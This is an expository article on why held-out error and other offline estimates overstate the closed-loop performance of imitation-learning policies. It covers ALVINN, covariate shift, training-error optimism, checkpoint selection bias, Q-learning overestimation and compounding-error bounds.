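# Overoptimistic performance estimates in imitation learning

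## Imitation learning and the two kinds of error

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make decisions by copying recorded behavior. The recordings come from an expert, which may be a person who drives a car or operates a robot, or a program. The usual motive, given by Bagnell (2015) in *An Invitation to Imitation*, is that people can demonstrate many tasks that they would find very hard to write down as rules. *Ecole* (2021), a paper on a software library for optimization solvers, mentions another motive, which is to get a faster substitute for an expert program that makes very good decisions but needs too much computing time.

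Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to an action. In behavior cloning, the simplest method, an engineer records the expert, pairs each situation (or *state*) with the action the expert took, and trains a model by supervised learning to predict the action from the state. The policy then acts on its own, and its actions affect the states it encounters later. One such run is called a rollout, and the number of decisions in it is the horizon, T.

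Closed-loop performance is how well the policy does in rollouts. It matters most, but rollouts take time and can wreck equipment, so developers often look first at an offline estimate, which uses only recorded data. The most common offline estimate is held-out error, which measures how badly the policy predicts the expert's actions on recordings kept out of training. It was already unclear in one of the first imitation learning projects whether held-out error deserves the trust people put in it.

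### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small neural network that steered the Navlab, a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau described the first version in *ALVINN* (1989). Its input was a 30-by-32 grid of brightness values from a video camera, an 8-by-32 grid of distances from a laser range finder, and one unit for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings a moment before. These inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 output units, each representing a steering direction from sharp left to sharp right. The correct direction was the curve that would bring the van to the center of the road seven meters ahead.

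Pomerleau wrote a program that drew 1,200 artificial road scenes and computed the right steering direction for each. The network learned from these scenes and not from a human driver, although later accounts, including Bagnell's, tend to say a driver was involved. After 40 passes through the scenes, the network came within two output units of the right answer on about 90% of new artificial scenes. It also drove the real van at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus.

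Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), ranks the tests he used. The score on new artificial images came last. He thought it more informative to let the network "drive" down a simulated road that scrolled according to an externally set speed and direction, and he called the runs on the van the best indication of all. The ranking makes sense because steering on a road changes the images the camera records next, while a wrong answer on a still image has no effect on the images that follow.

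An advantage of the artificial scenes was that the program placed the van at many positions and angles relative to the road, so the training set included plenty of off-center views, each paired with the correct way back. Pomerleau wanted to replace the scenes with real driving because realistic scenes of highways or open country would have needed a prohibitively complex generator. He recognized in 1989 that the network would then need examples of how to return to the center after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

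*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes a problem with training a network to drive by imitating a person. The network trained on live camera images while a person drove the van, with the person's current steering direction as the target. Because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, the training data contain no views from the edge and no examples of steering back from it. When the network drives on its own, it will sometimes stray from the center and then need a response that nobody demonstrated.

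The thesis explains why Pomerleau rejected the obvious remedy of having the driver swerve on purpose. Someone would have to turn training off while the van left the center and back on while it returned, or the network would also learn to swerve off the road. The driver would have to swerve on every kind of road, including some with traffic.

He instead used software to create the missing views. It shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of a quarter of a meter, and moved nearby pixels more than distant ones to keep the perspective right. With the original image, each frame gave 15 training examples, which replaced 15 older ones in a store of 200. The network trained once on the whole store before the next frame came in. About 50 rounds, or five minutes of driving at about four miles per hour, were enough to train it.

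A view from a new position is no use without the right answer for that position, and the driver had given an answer only for the original one. The thesis, where the images are rotated as well as shifted, fills the gap with a simple model of steering. Suppose that the driver is on an arc of radius $r_p$, and pick the point on that arc a distance $l$ ahead, roughly where the van will be in two or three seconds. If the altered image puts the van $s$ meters to the side and turns it by an angle $\theta$, the new steering radius $r$ is the one that leads to the same point:

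$$d_p = r_p - \sqrt{r_p^2 - l^2}, \qquad d = \cos\theta\,(d_p + s + l\tan\theta), \qquad r = \frac{l^2 + d^2}{2d}$$

Here $d_p$ is how far the original van would miss the point if it went straight, and $d$ is the same distance for the displaced van. If the driver is going straight, the point is 20 meters ahead and the shift is half a meter, the formula gives a gentle curve back toward the center, with a radius of about 400 meters.

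The training examples of recovery therefore came from geometry. This worked because roads are nearly flat and the right correction is easy to calculate, conditions that few other tasks meet. But a shifted image includes a strip of ground that was outside the camera's view, and Pomerleau's first way of filling the strip smeared the painted lines sideways. The length of the smear correlated closely with the correct steering direction, so the network learned to steer by the smear. It drove badly on the road, where there was no smear. A better way of filling the strip cut the average steering error on 100 real test images from 3.5 output units to 2.2. That test could expose the fault because its images were unaltered. A test set of shifted images would have contained the same smears, and the faulty network would probably have done well on it.

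Pomerleau also compared three networks on 100 meters of bicycle path. The one trained on plain camera images soon drove off the right side. With shifted and rotated images added, the van stayed on the path, averaging 28.9 centimeters right of center with a standard deviation of 62.7 centimeters. Adding the store of older examples as well reduced the average to 2.7 centimeters and the standard deviation to 14.8. Pomerleau attributed the first network's failure to overlearning the long right turn at the end of the training stretch, rather than to missing recoveries. The altered images added both recoveries and variety, so the comparison doesn't show how much each helped.

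### Disagreement on whose states?

The difficulty has a compact statement, for which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, supply the notation. Write $\pi$ for the learned policy and $\pi^*$ for the expert. Each of them, when it acts for T steps, passes through some states often and others seldom or never. This pattern is its state distribution, $d_\pi$ for the learner and $d_{\pi^*}$ for the expert. Let $\ell(s,\pi)$ be the probability that the policy and the expert choose different actions in state $s$. Two averages are then possible:

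$$\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}[\ell(s,\pi)]$$

The first kind of error, the per-step error, is the expected disagreement between the policy and the expert over the states that the expert visits. The second kind uses the same policy, expert and measure of disagreement, but averages over the states that the learner itself visits. Behavior cloning makes the first kind small, and held-out error estimates it, but the learner incurs the second kind during a rollout.

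Suppose a car is either in the center of its lane or at the edge, and the expert is always in the center. In the center, the policy errs once in a hundred steps, and any error puts the car at the edge. The policy has not been trained on the edge. Suppose it always steers wrongly there, so the car stays at the edge. A held-out test correctly measures the policy's per-step error as 1%. Yet over a run of 100 steps, the car spends an average of about 37 at the edge, and the policy's action differs from the expert's on about 37% of all steps. If the policy instead happened to steer back correctly whenever it reached the edge, the disagreement in rollouts would drop to about 1%. The held-out error is the same in both cases because no recording of the expert contains the edge.

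More held-out data would not help, since it would all come from the center of the lane. This is easy to miss because held-out data are the standard safeguard against overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its particular training examples and so does worse on new examples from the same source. Covariate shift is a different problem: the inputs in use differ from those in training, while the correct response to each input stays the same. Test inputs reveal it only if they come from the situations the policy will encounter in use.

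Bagnell shows how to tell the two kinds of error apart with a car in a video game. A person drives a few laps, a linear model learns to predict the steering from the screen image, and the learned policy soon drives off the road. The model fitted its training data well, so it was not too simple for the task. Its held-out error was close to its training error, and a very large training set did not fix the problem, so overfitting was not the cause either. The remaining explanation is that the policy's actions affect its later inputs. In his words, "learning errors cascade in imitation learning but are independent in supervised learning". One small mistake leads to an unfamiliar image, which makes another mistake more likely. Bagnell describes the case informally and gives no error figures for it, so it is useful mainly as an example of how to diagnose such failures.

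Covariate shift can occur without feedback. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network that learned to drive on a dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other, because it had come to rely on the ditch, which was now on the left. This kind of shift comes from a change in the environment, which a developer can look for before running the policy. The shift in the lane example comes from the policy's own errors, so it differs between policies and occurs even when the road, weather and camera exactly match the recordings.

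### The claim that learners are too optimistic

From cases like these it is a short step to a general claim: learners are nearly always too optimistic about their own performance. Bagnell's report argues for a part of this, the part that concerns the change of states, though it does not put the claim in that general form. *Optimism* here means a quantity, the amount by which estimated performance exceeds true performance, and it needs no learner with opinions about itself. If $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is the error that a developer reports for a policy, then, measured in disagreements with the expert, the optimism is

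$$\varepsilon_\pi - \hat{\varepsilon} \;=\; (\varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon}) \;+\; (\varepsilon_\pi - \varepsilon)$$

The difference $(\varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon})$ is bias from the way the error is estimated. It appears when a developer reports the error on the training data, or tests many policies on one held-out set and reports the best score. This bias doesn't depend on the policy taking actions, so image classifiers can have it too. Testing an already chosen policy once on a fresh held-out set brings the difference to zero on average.

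The term $(\varepsilon_\pi - \varepsilon)$ is the effect of the change in state distribution. Handling expert recordings more carefully doesn't change it, because those recordings only provide information about $\varepsilon$. There is good reason to expect the term to be positive, since training fits the policy only to the expert's states, but the definitions don't require it. It was close to zero in the lane example with correct recoveries, and it can even be negative. For example, after a car stops in a ditch, the policy may agree with the expert at every later step because the expert would also stay still, even though the trip has failed.

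That last case also shows that disagreement with the expert is only a proxy for what people want from a policy. Ross and colleagues define a separate task cost and sum it over the states the learner visits. Some disagreements add nothing to this cost, such as passing a tree on the left where the expert passed on the right, while a single one at the wrong moment may end the run. A developer who expects a high success rate because held-out error is low is also assuming that agreement with the expert means success at the task.

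Different parts of the claim need different kinds of evidence. A statistical argument can establish only the sign of the bias in $\hat{\varepsilon}$ under stated conditions, though it does so for any task. For feedback, proofs can bound the worst case. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives a bound that grows with the square of the horizon, but "nearly always" is a claim about typical cases. Controlled experiments can hold the policy fixed and vary whether its actions affect what it meets next. This is the only clean way to attribute a loss of performance to feedback, but each experiment covers only a few tasks. Studies that score many policies both offline and in rollouts provide the most direct evidence on "nearly always", because they can measure how often the offline score was misleading and by how much. They provide weaker evidence about the cause,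 since a poor match between the two scores may come from the change of states, a biased estimate, or disagreements with the expert that never mattered to the task.

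## Why estimates come out too high even when nothing shifts

Even if a policy encountered the same states as the expert, in the same proportions, a developer could still report an error well below the true one. This tends to happen whenever the data used to estimate the error was also used to train the policy or to choose it from several candidates.

### Scoring a policy on its own training data

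A model's error on its training data is usually lower than its error on new data. *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* (Efron, 1986) explains why. Fitting selects a model because its predictions are close to the training data, including the random noise in that data, so testing on the same data makes the model look more accurate than it is.

Efron also worked out the size of the effect, and *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) gives his result in its simplest form, for squared error. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the recorded situations, $y_i$ the expert's action in situation $x_i$ (a steering angle, say), and $\hat f(x_i)$ the trained model's prediction. The expert is a little inconsistent, so $y_i$ varies around its average with variance $\sigma^2$. Now imagine that the expert goes through the same situations again and produces fresh actions $\tilde y_i$. The expected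 squared error on a fresh action exceeds the expected squared error on the old one by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde y_i-\hat f(x_i))^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(y_i-\hat f(x_i))^2\big]=2\,\mathbb{E}\big[y_i\hat f(x_i)\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde y_i\hat f(x_i)\big]=2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(y_i,\hat f(x_i)\big)$$

The squared terms cancel because the old and fresh actions have the same mean and variance. The cross terms don't cancel, because $y_i$ influenced the training and $\tilde y_i$ did not. Averaging over all the points gives the optimism of training error:

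$$\text{optimism}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}\big(y_i,\hat f(x_i)\big)$$

The covariance measures how strongly each recorded action pulls the model's prediction for the same situation toward that action. It would be zero for a model whose predictions did not depend on its training data.

In linear regression with $d$ parameters, the prediction at each point is a weighted sum of all the recorded actions. The covariance at point $i$ is $\sigma^2$ times the weight that $y_i$ has in its own prediction, and these weights add up to $d$. The optimism is therefore $2d\sigma^2/n$. With 20 parameters, 100 points, $\sigma^2=1$ and a true relation that is linear, the expected training error is $\sigma^2(1-d/n)=0.8$, and the expected error on fresh responses at the same inputs is $\sigma^2(1+d/n)=1.2$. A model that always predicted the expert's average action in each situation would have an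 expected error of 1.0, which is higher than the fitted model's expected training error.

The gap shrinks as data accumulate. Efron fitted a two-parameter model to a football kicker's 100 field-goal attempts to predict success or failure from distance. The model got 31 wrong, and Efron estimated the bias of that 31% error rate at only 1.2 percentage points. When he refitted the model to a random 20 of the kicks, it got 8 wrong, and the estimated bias rose to 6.6 points.

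Large neural networks are often at the other extreme, with enough parameters to reproduce every recorded action exactly. Then $\hat f(x_i)=y_i$, each covariance equals $\sigma^2$, and the training error is zero while the error on fresh responses is $2\sigma^2$. Statisticians divide the sum of the covariances by $\sigma^2$ to get a model's effective degrees of freedom. This number is $d$ for linear regression and $n$ for any model that fits its data exactly, however well or badly the model does in new situations. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) extends effective degrees of freedom beyond the recorded inputs by calculating them from an estimate of prediction error.

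New inputs matter in imitation learning because a new recording never repeats the old situations exactly. Prediction is usually harder at new inputs than at the training inputs, as Efron found in a small simulation. In the regression example, the expected error rises from 1.2 to about 1.25 if the new inputs come from the same normal distribution as the old ones. When the expert is a deterministic program, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the covariance formula gives no optimism. Any optimism in the training error then comes from situations that the recordings missed, even though the expert visits them about as often as before.

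### The best of several candidates

Held-out recordings, or test rollouts, remove this bias for a single policy. It comes back when a developer uses them to choose. Training usually saves a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the policy at different stages, and the developer tests several and keeps the best. Suppose there are ten, all with a true success rate of 60%, and each gets 20 independent rollouts. One checkpoint's measured success rate has a standard deviation of

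$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{20}}\approx 0.11$$

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 60%, and each is scored on 20 rollouts, so that the scores have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected score of the best checkpoint is about $60+1.54\times 11\approx 77\%$. (An exact binomial calculation gives a little over 76%.) This is about 17 points too high, even though each of the 200 rollouts was a fair test of closed-loop performance. An ordinary confidence interval around the highest score doesn't correct for this, because it is valid only if the checkpoint wasn't chosen for its score.

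Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the effect for business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the highest. A short proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out, shows that the average disappointment can't be negative. Call the true values $v_i$ and the unbiased estimates $\tilde v_i$. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is truly best. Then

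$$\tilde v_{i^*}-v_{i^*}\;\ge\;\tilde v_{i^*}-v_{i'}\;\ge\;\tilde v_{i'}-v_{i'}$$

The left inequality holds because no option is truly better than $i'$, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The estimate for any option fixed in advance is unbiased, so the last expression averages zero and the first averages zero or more. The proof doesn't require the estimates to be normal or independent, and it also covers training, which picks one parameter setting out of all possible ones. If training finds the setting with the lowest training error, its expected optimism is never negative.

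The proof doesn't give the size of the bias. The bias grows with the number of options, but ever more slowly. In the figures from Smith and Winkler that Ben-Haim reproduces, it is 0.85 standard deviations for three options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For a given number of options with independent errors, the bias is largest when their true values are equal. If one option is much better than the rest, the developer will usually pick it on merit, and its estimate will be nearly unbiased. Smaller differences still leave a bias. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces some of the original figures because of a fault in the simulation. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the corrected bias is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as first published. For checkpoints tested on 20 rollouts, one standard deviation is 11 percentage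 points, so three checkpoints with true success rates of 49%, 60% and 71% would have a bias of about six points.

The effect is smaller when the options share errors. If every checkpoint starts from the same 20 arrangements of objects and those happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, so the luck doesn't affect which checkpoint is chosen. More rollouts also reduce the effect. With 200 per checkpoint, the winner's expected score falls from 77% to about 65%.

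Smith and Winkler propose averaging each estimate with a prior guess, giving more weight to whichever is less noisy. A developer who expected the checkpoints' true success rates to center on 60%, with a standard deviation of five points, would revise a score of 77% to about 63%. They proved that choosing by these revised values removes the disappointment on average. Ben-Haim points out that the prior can be hard to obtain. A developer with a new robot and a new task may have little idea how much checkpoints usually differ, but can still run a second set of rollouts on the chosen checkpoint, which doesn't require that knowledge.

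Picking a learning rate, a network size or a set of camera views because it gave a lower held-out error has the same effect, even though it doesn't look like a competition. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured the effect on 13 standard classification problems with tenfold cross-validation. This method splits the data into ten parts, tests on each part a model trained on the other nine, and averages the ten errors. In one version, they tuned two settings of the classifier on all the data, then cross-validated with those settings fixed. In the other, they tuned the settings again in each of the ten rounds, using only that round's training data. The first version gave a lower error on all 13 problems, by a statistically significant margin on 11. The errors were 26.28% and 27.47% on breast cancer data,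 and 3.74% and 4.28% on thyroid data.

A gap of one percentage point was often as large as the differences between competing learning algorithms, even though only two settings were being tuned. These were not imitation tasks, so the numbers may not carry over to robots. But the procedure is the same for a cloned policy's held-out error, and imitation learning projects often tune many more than two settings.

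Selection can also make the chosen model worse. Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier that had one scale setting for all its inputs with a more flexible version that had a separate setting for each input. The flexible version could reproduce the simple one exactly, so with ideal tuning it would do at least as well. On a heart dataset, it had a better selection score (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but a higher test error (22.8% against 16.7%), because the tuning had fitted chance features of the sample. A developer who trusted the selection score would have deployed the worse classifier and expected it to outperform the other.

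### Maximizing over noisy value estimates

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards instead of an expert's example, a similar choice takes place inside the algorithm, many thousands of times. Developers of imitation systems meet it when they improve a cloned policy with rewards or use learned values to judge one. The standard example is Q-learning. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$, and when the action brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, it moves the estimate toward

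$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The maximum stands for the assumption that the system will act as well as possible from $s'$ on.

The estimates contain errors, and the maximum favors the actions whose errors happen to be positive. The general statement takes one line. For random estimates $X_1,\dots,X_n$, the largest is at least as large as any particular $X_j$, so $\mathbb{E}[\max_i X_i]\ge\mathbb{E}[X_j]$ for every $j$, and therefore

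$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i X_i\big]\;\ge\;\max_i\,\mathbb{E}[X_i]$$

The two sides are equal only if an option with the highest true mean always has the highest estimate. If you toss two fair coins and score heads as 1 and tails as 0, each score has a mean of 0.5, but the higher of the two averages 0.75.

In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz (1993) calculated the bias for a simple case. If $n$ actions have the same true value, and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between $-b$ and $b$, a single update overestimates by $\gamma b(n-1)/(n+1)$ on average. With five actions, errors of up to 0.1 and $\gamma=0.9$, that is 0.06. This small excess can build up over many updates, because the inflated value for $s'$ goes into the estimate for $s$, which goes into the estimate for the state before it, and each update takes a new maximum.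 In one of their simulations, a robot had to reach a goal worth a reward of 1. With one type of neural network, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, and the robot failed to learn a reasonable policy. Thrun and Schwartz expected much less bias in games, where few moves are good and the best one often stands out.

van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, removed the upward push by separating choice from evaluation. His method divides the observations at random into two sets, A and B, and makes a separate unbiased estimate of every option from each. Set A picks the option and set B supplies its value. The luck that made an option win in A has no bearing on its score in B, so on average B gives the chosen option's true value. Applied to the ten checkpoints, this means choosing with ten rollouts each and scoring the winner on its other ten. The expected score is then 60%, where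 using all 20 for both purposes gave about 77%.

Double Q-learning does this with two tables of values. At each step the algorithm picks one table at random to update, uses that table to find the best next action, and takes the action's value from the other table. Because each table is updated with the other's values, the two are not perfectly independent, and some error remains. The method can also underestimate the value of the best action, because the first table will sometimes pick an inferior action, and the second table will correctly give that action a lower value. Q-learning needs the value of the best action, so van Hasselt says that his algorithm is not a full solution. A developer who is going to deploy the selected checkpoint needs the value of that checkpoint, even if another one is better, so for this purpose the lower value is correct.

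### How nearly is "nearly always"?

All three mechanisms raise the estimate on average. Saying that individual estimates are "nearly always" too high is a stronger claim, and whether it holds depends on the procedure. In the checkpoint example, if the rollouts are independent, the best of the ten checkpoints scores above its true rate of 60% in more than 99% of cases. A checkpoint chosen in advance and tested on 20 rollouts scores above 60% in 42% of cases, below 60% in 40%, and exactly 60% in the rest.

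Even error on the training data is not always too low. Efron simulated 100 data sets of 20 points each and fitted a classifier to each one. The average training error was 25.4%, while the average true error was 34.2%. Yet the true error exceeded the training error in only 80% of the data sets. After Efron added his estimate of the bias to the training error, the true error exceeded the corrected figure in 54% of them, close to the 50% expected of an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low.

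A fresh test set avoids the bias if it is used only once. Cawley and Talbot found that the error averaged over 100 separate validation sets closely matched the true error. But for the settings that did best on a particular validation set, the error on that set was strongly biased. The bias in a test result therefore depends on how many decisions have already relied on the test set, which is seldom clear from published results.

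Cross-validation can be too pessimistic because each round trains on only part of the data, while the final policy trains on all of it and is usually somewhat better. In the regression example with normally distributed inputs, fivefold cross-validation trains on 80 of the 100 points and gives an expected error of about 1.34, compared with about 1.25 for the model trained on all 100. The difference shrinks with more rounds. If each round leaves out a single point, the result estimates the error of a model trained on one point fewer. *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule* (Efron, 1983) described cross-validation as nearly unbiased.

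This holds for independent data points, but frames from one demonstration are far from independent. Two video frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same picture and call for almost the same action. A random split by frame puts one in the training set and its near-copy in the test set, so the held-out error behaves much like training error. Splitting by whole demonstrations avoids this.

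The choice of error measure can also make a good policy look bad. If the expert passes a tree on the left half the time and on the right half the time, a policy that always goes left never hits the tree, but counting every disagreement with the expert as a failure would put its success rate at 50%. Squared error can even rank this policy below one that drives straight into the tree. If a left turn is −1, straight ahead is 0 and a right turn is 1, the policy that always turns left matches the expert half the time and is off by 2 the other half, so its average squared error is 2. The policy that drives into the tree is always off by 1, so its average squared error is 1.

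## What proofs say about small errors over long tasks

Even if a developer has avoided all these biases and knows a policy's per-step error ε exactly, the policy's own actions still affect which states it reaches. Ross and Bagnell derived their quadratic bound for this effect, and Ross and colleagues restated the theorem in the form used here.

### Two runs that coincide until the first disagreement

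Let each of the T steps in a run have a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ acts. The cost can be anything the developer cares about, such as 1 for every step that a car spends off the road. The theorem is

$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

Here ε is still the per-step error on the expert's states.

To see where the square comes from, imagine that the expert and the policy start in the same state and meet the same chance events, such as gusts of wind. They stay in the same states and pay the same costs until they first choose different actions. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at step $t$ of an expert run, so that ε is the average of $e_1,\dots,e_T$. The probability that the two runs have separated by step $t$ is at most

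$$e_1+e_2+\dots+e_t$$

which is $t\varepsilon$ if the error is the same at every step. This sum needs only error rates on the expert's states, because the policy is still in those states when the first disagreement occurs.

After the separation, nothing is known about how the policy behaves, so the proof allows for the worst: the policy pays 1 and the expert pays 0 at every remaining step. The expected extra cost at step $t$ is then no more than the probability that the runs have separated by step $t$. Adding up over the run gives

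$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}e_i\;=\;\sum_{i=1}^{T}(T-i+1)\,e_i\;\le\;T\sum_{i=1}^{T}e_i\;=\;T^2\varepsilon$$

With equal errors at every step, the middle expression is $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, about half the bound. Chi's lecture slides, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2023), write it as $T\varepsilon+(T-1)\varepsilon+\dots+\varepsilon$, because a mistake at the first step can spoil all $T$ steps, a mistake at the second can spoil $T-1$, and so on. In ordinary supervised learning, each mistake spoils only one prediction, so the total is $T\varepsilon$.

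The full $T^2\varepsilon$ arises when the mistakes come at the start. Suppose the policy goes wrong at the first step in a fraction $\varepsilon T$ of runs, incurs the maximum cost at every step of those runs, and makes no other mistakes on the expert's states. Its total cost is then $(1-\varepsilon T)J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$. Ross and Bagnell constructed an example with this cost to show that improving the bound requires further assumptions.

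Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, derived the same $T^2\varepsilon$ bound by classifying each expert run as good if the policy agrees with the expert at every step, and bad otherwise. Bad runs have a total probability of at most $T\varepsilon$, and each can lose at most $T$ units of reward.

They also studied experts who act partly at random. If a deterministic policy disagrees with such an expert's sampled actions with probability at most ε at each step, their bound on the loss is $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,T^2$. With 1,000 steps and rewards of at most 1 per step, this is below the trivial maximum of 1,000 only if ε is below one in four million. If the expert is optimal, the bound can be $4\varepsilon T^3$ instead, which falls in proportion to ε. This bound becomes informative at the same threshold, so an optimal expert mainly helps developers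 whose clone is already very accurate.

For tasks with no fixed end, the discount factor γ replaces the horizon. Chi bounds the lost value by $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. A discount factor of 0.999 corresponds to a horizon of about 1,000 steps.

### A thousand steps at one error in a thousand

Take a task with T = 1,000 and a policy with ε = 0.001, and suppose there is no recovery: once the policy has left the expert's path, all its later actions are wrong. Let the chance of leaving be 0.001 at every step. Held-out error correctly shows 99.9% agreement with the expert, which suggests one mistake per run. The chance that the policy leaves the expert's path at some point is

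$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

and the expected number of wrong steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{1000}\left(1-0.999^{t}\right)\approx 368$$

About 37% of runs contain no mistakes, and the others average about 580 each. If success means staying on the expert's path to the end, a policy with 99.9% accuracy succeeds about 37% of the time.

The table shows the same calculation for other error rates, still with 1,000 steps and no recovery.

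| Per-step error ε | Mistakes per run suggested by held-out error | Chance of leaving the expert's path | Expected wrong steps | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | over 99.9% | 901 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 63% | 368 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 48 | 100 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 5 | 10 |

A run of 1,000 steps can contain at most 1,000 mistakes, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/T. Below that level, errors visibly grow with the horizon. At ε = 0.0001, doubling the run from 1,000 to 2,000 steps raises the expected number of wrong steps from 48 to 187, almost four times as many.

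Quadratic growth doesn't require that mistakes be permanent. Ross and colleagues cite an example that Kääriäinen published in 2006, in which a model trained to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item must later rely on its own previous output. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12$$

The formula fits a sequence of zeros and ones in which a mistake flips all later outputs until another mistake flips them back. For T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, it gives 284 wrong outputs. The accidental corrections reduce the total, but they are as rare as the mistakes.

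### When the expert could have recovered

The harm from a single mistake depends on how easily the expert can recover from it. Ross and colleagues capture this with a constant $u$, the most that the total cost can rise when the policy, rather than the expert, chooses one action and the expert then takes over for the rest of the run. If the expert can get back to its usual path within a few steps, $u$ is small. If one mistake ruins the run, $u$ can be as large as $T$. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, $u$ is at most 1, because only the policy's one action can disagree.

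Their theorem for this case is

$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon_\pi$$

The proof starts with a run in which the expert makes every decision. The policy then takes over the first step, then the first two, and so on, while the expert makes the remaining decisions. Each change adds at most $u$ times the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at the newly added step. After $T$ changes, the policy makes every decision, and the additions sum to at most $uT\varepsilon_\pi$.

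This bound grows only linearly with the horizon, but its error term is $\varepsilon_\pi$, which held-out error doesn't estimate. In the lane example, the expert could have steered back from the edge at once, and $u$ is 1 when the cost counts disagreements, yet the policy went wrong on about 37% of its steps. A clone can therefore do badly even when the expert could recover easily. Methods that collect the expert's answers in the learner's own states get their linear guarantees from this theorem, because they make $\varepsilon_\pi$ itself small.

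Held-out error becomes informative about $\varepsilon_\pi$ if the expert sometimes visits the states that the policy will reach. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, measure this with a ratio C. No state may be more than C times as frequent when the policy acts as when the expert acts, that is, $d_\pi(s)\le C\,d_{\pi^*}(s)$ for every state $s$. Then

$$\varepsilon_\pi=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\ell(s,\pi)\;\le\;C\sum_s d_{\pi^*}(s)\,\ell(s,\pi)=C\varepsilon$$

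and together with the earlier bounds this gives

$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+\min\left(T\,C\,u\,\varepsilon,\;T^2\varepsilon\right)$$

Suppose the expert is at the edge of the lane 1% of the time and the policy's average error over the expert's states is 0.1%. Even if all its errors occur at the edge, the policy errs there at most 10% of the time, so it usually steers back at once. C is at most 100 here, because the policy can't be at the edge more than 100% of the time. Over 1,000 steps with $u=1$, the bound falls from 1,000 wrong steps to 100.

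The same paper restates the $T^2\varepsilon$ theorem from Ross and colleagues, but averages ε over the learner's states instead of the expert's. That version is also true, because $u$ never exceeds T when costs lie between 0 and 1, though it doesn't link held-out error to performance.

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes by C and realizability, assuming unlimited expert data. An expert is realizable if some policy the learner could choose reproduces the expert's behavior exactly.

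In the easy case, the expert is realizable, so the learner can drive ε to zero with enough data. Both bounds are then zero for any horizon.

In the hard regime, the expert isn't realizable and never visits some states that the learner reaches, so C is infinite. Quadratic growth is then unavoidable in the worst case unless the learner can consult the expert again. The learner may be unable to match the expert because the policy's camera misses something the human driver sees, the model is too simple, or the optimization falls short.

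What Spencer and colleagues call the Goldilocks regime lies between them. Here the expert isn't realizable but C is finite, and they suspect that many practical problems are of this kind. When a simulator is available, they propose running the policy in it, estimating how often the policy visits each kind of state compared with the expert, and giving more weight in training to expert recordings from states that the policy visits relatively often. If the average error in the estimated ratios is at most γ (not a discount factor here), the extra cost is at most $Tu(\varepsilon+\gamma)$, where ε is now the reweighted error. This bound doesn't contain C, but the method still needs the expert's recordings to include the relevant states.

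Spencer and colleagues then found that the field's usual test problems mostly fall within the easy regime. They trained policies on 25 runs of an expert program in several simulated control tasks and averaged the results over seven random seeds. On a pole-balancing task, the clone matched the expert's score of 500. On the walking tasks, it scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496 on Walker2d, and 4,605 against 4,487 on HalfCheetah. Its worst result was 3,353 against 4,186 on Ant, where scores varied enormously between runs. Spencer and colleagues used better optimization and different model classes to get reasonable results from cloning where earlier papers had reported weak ones.

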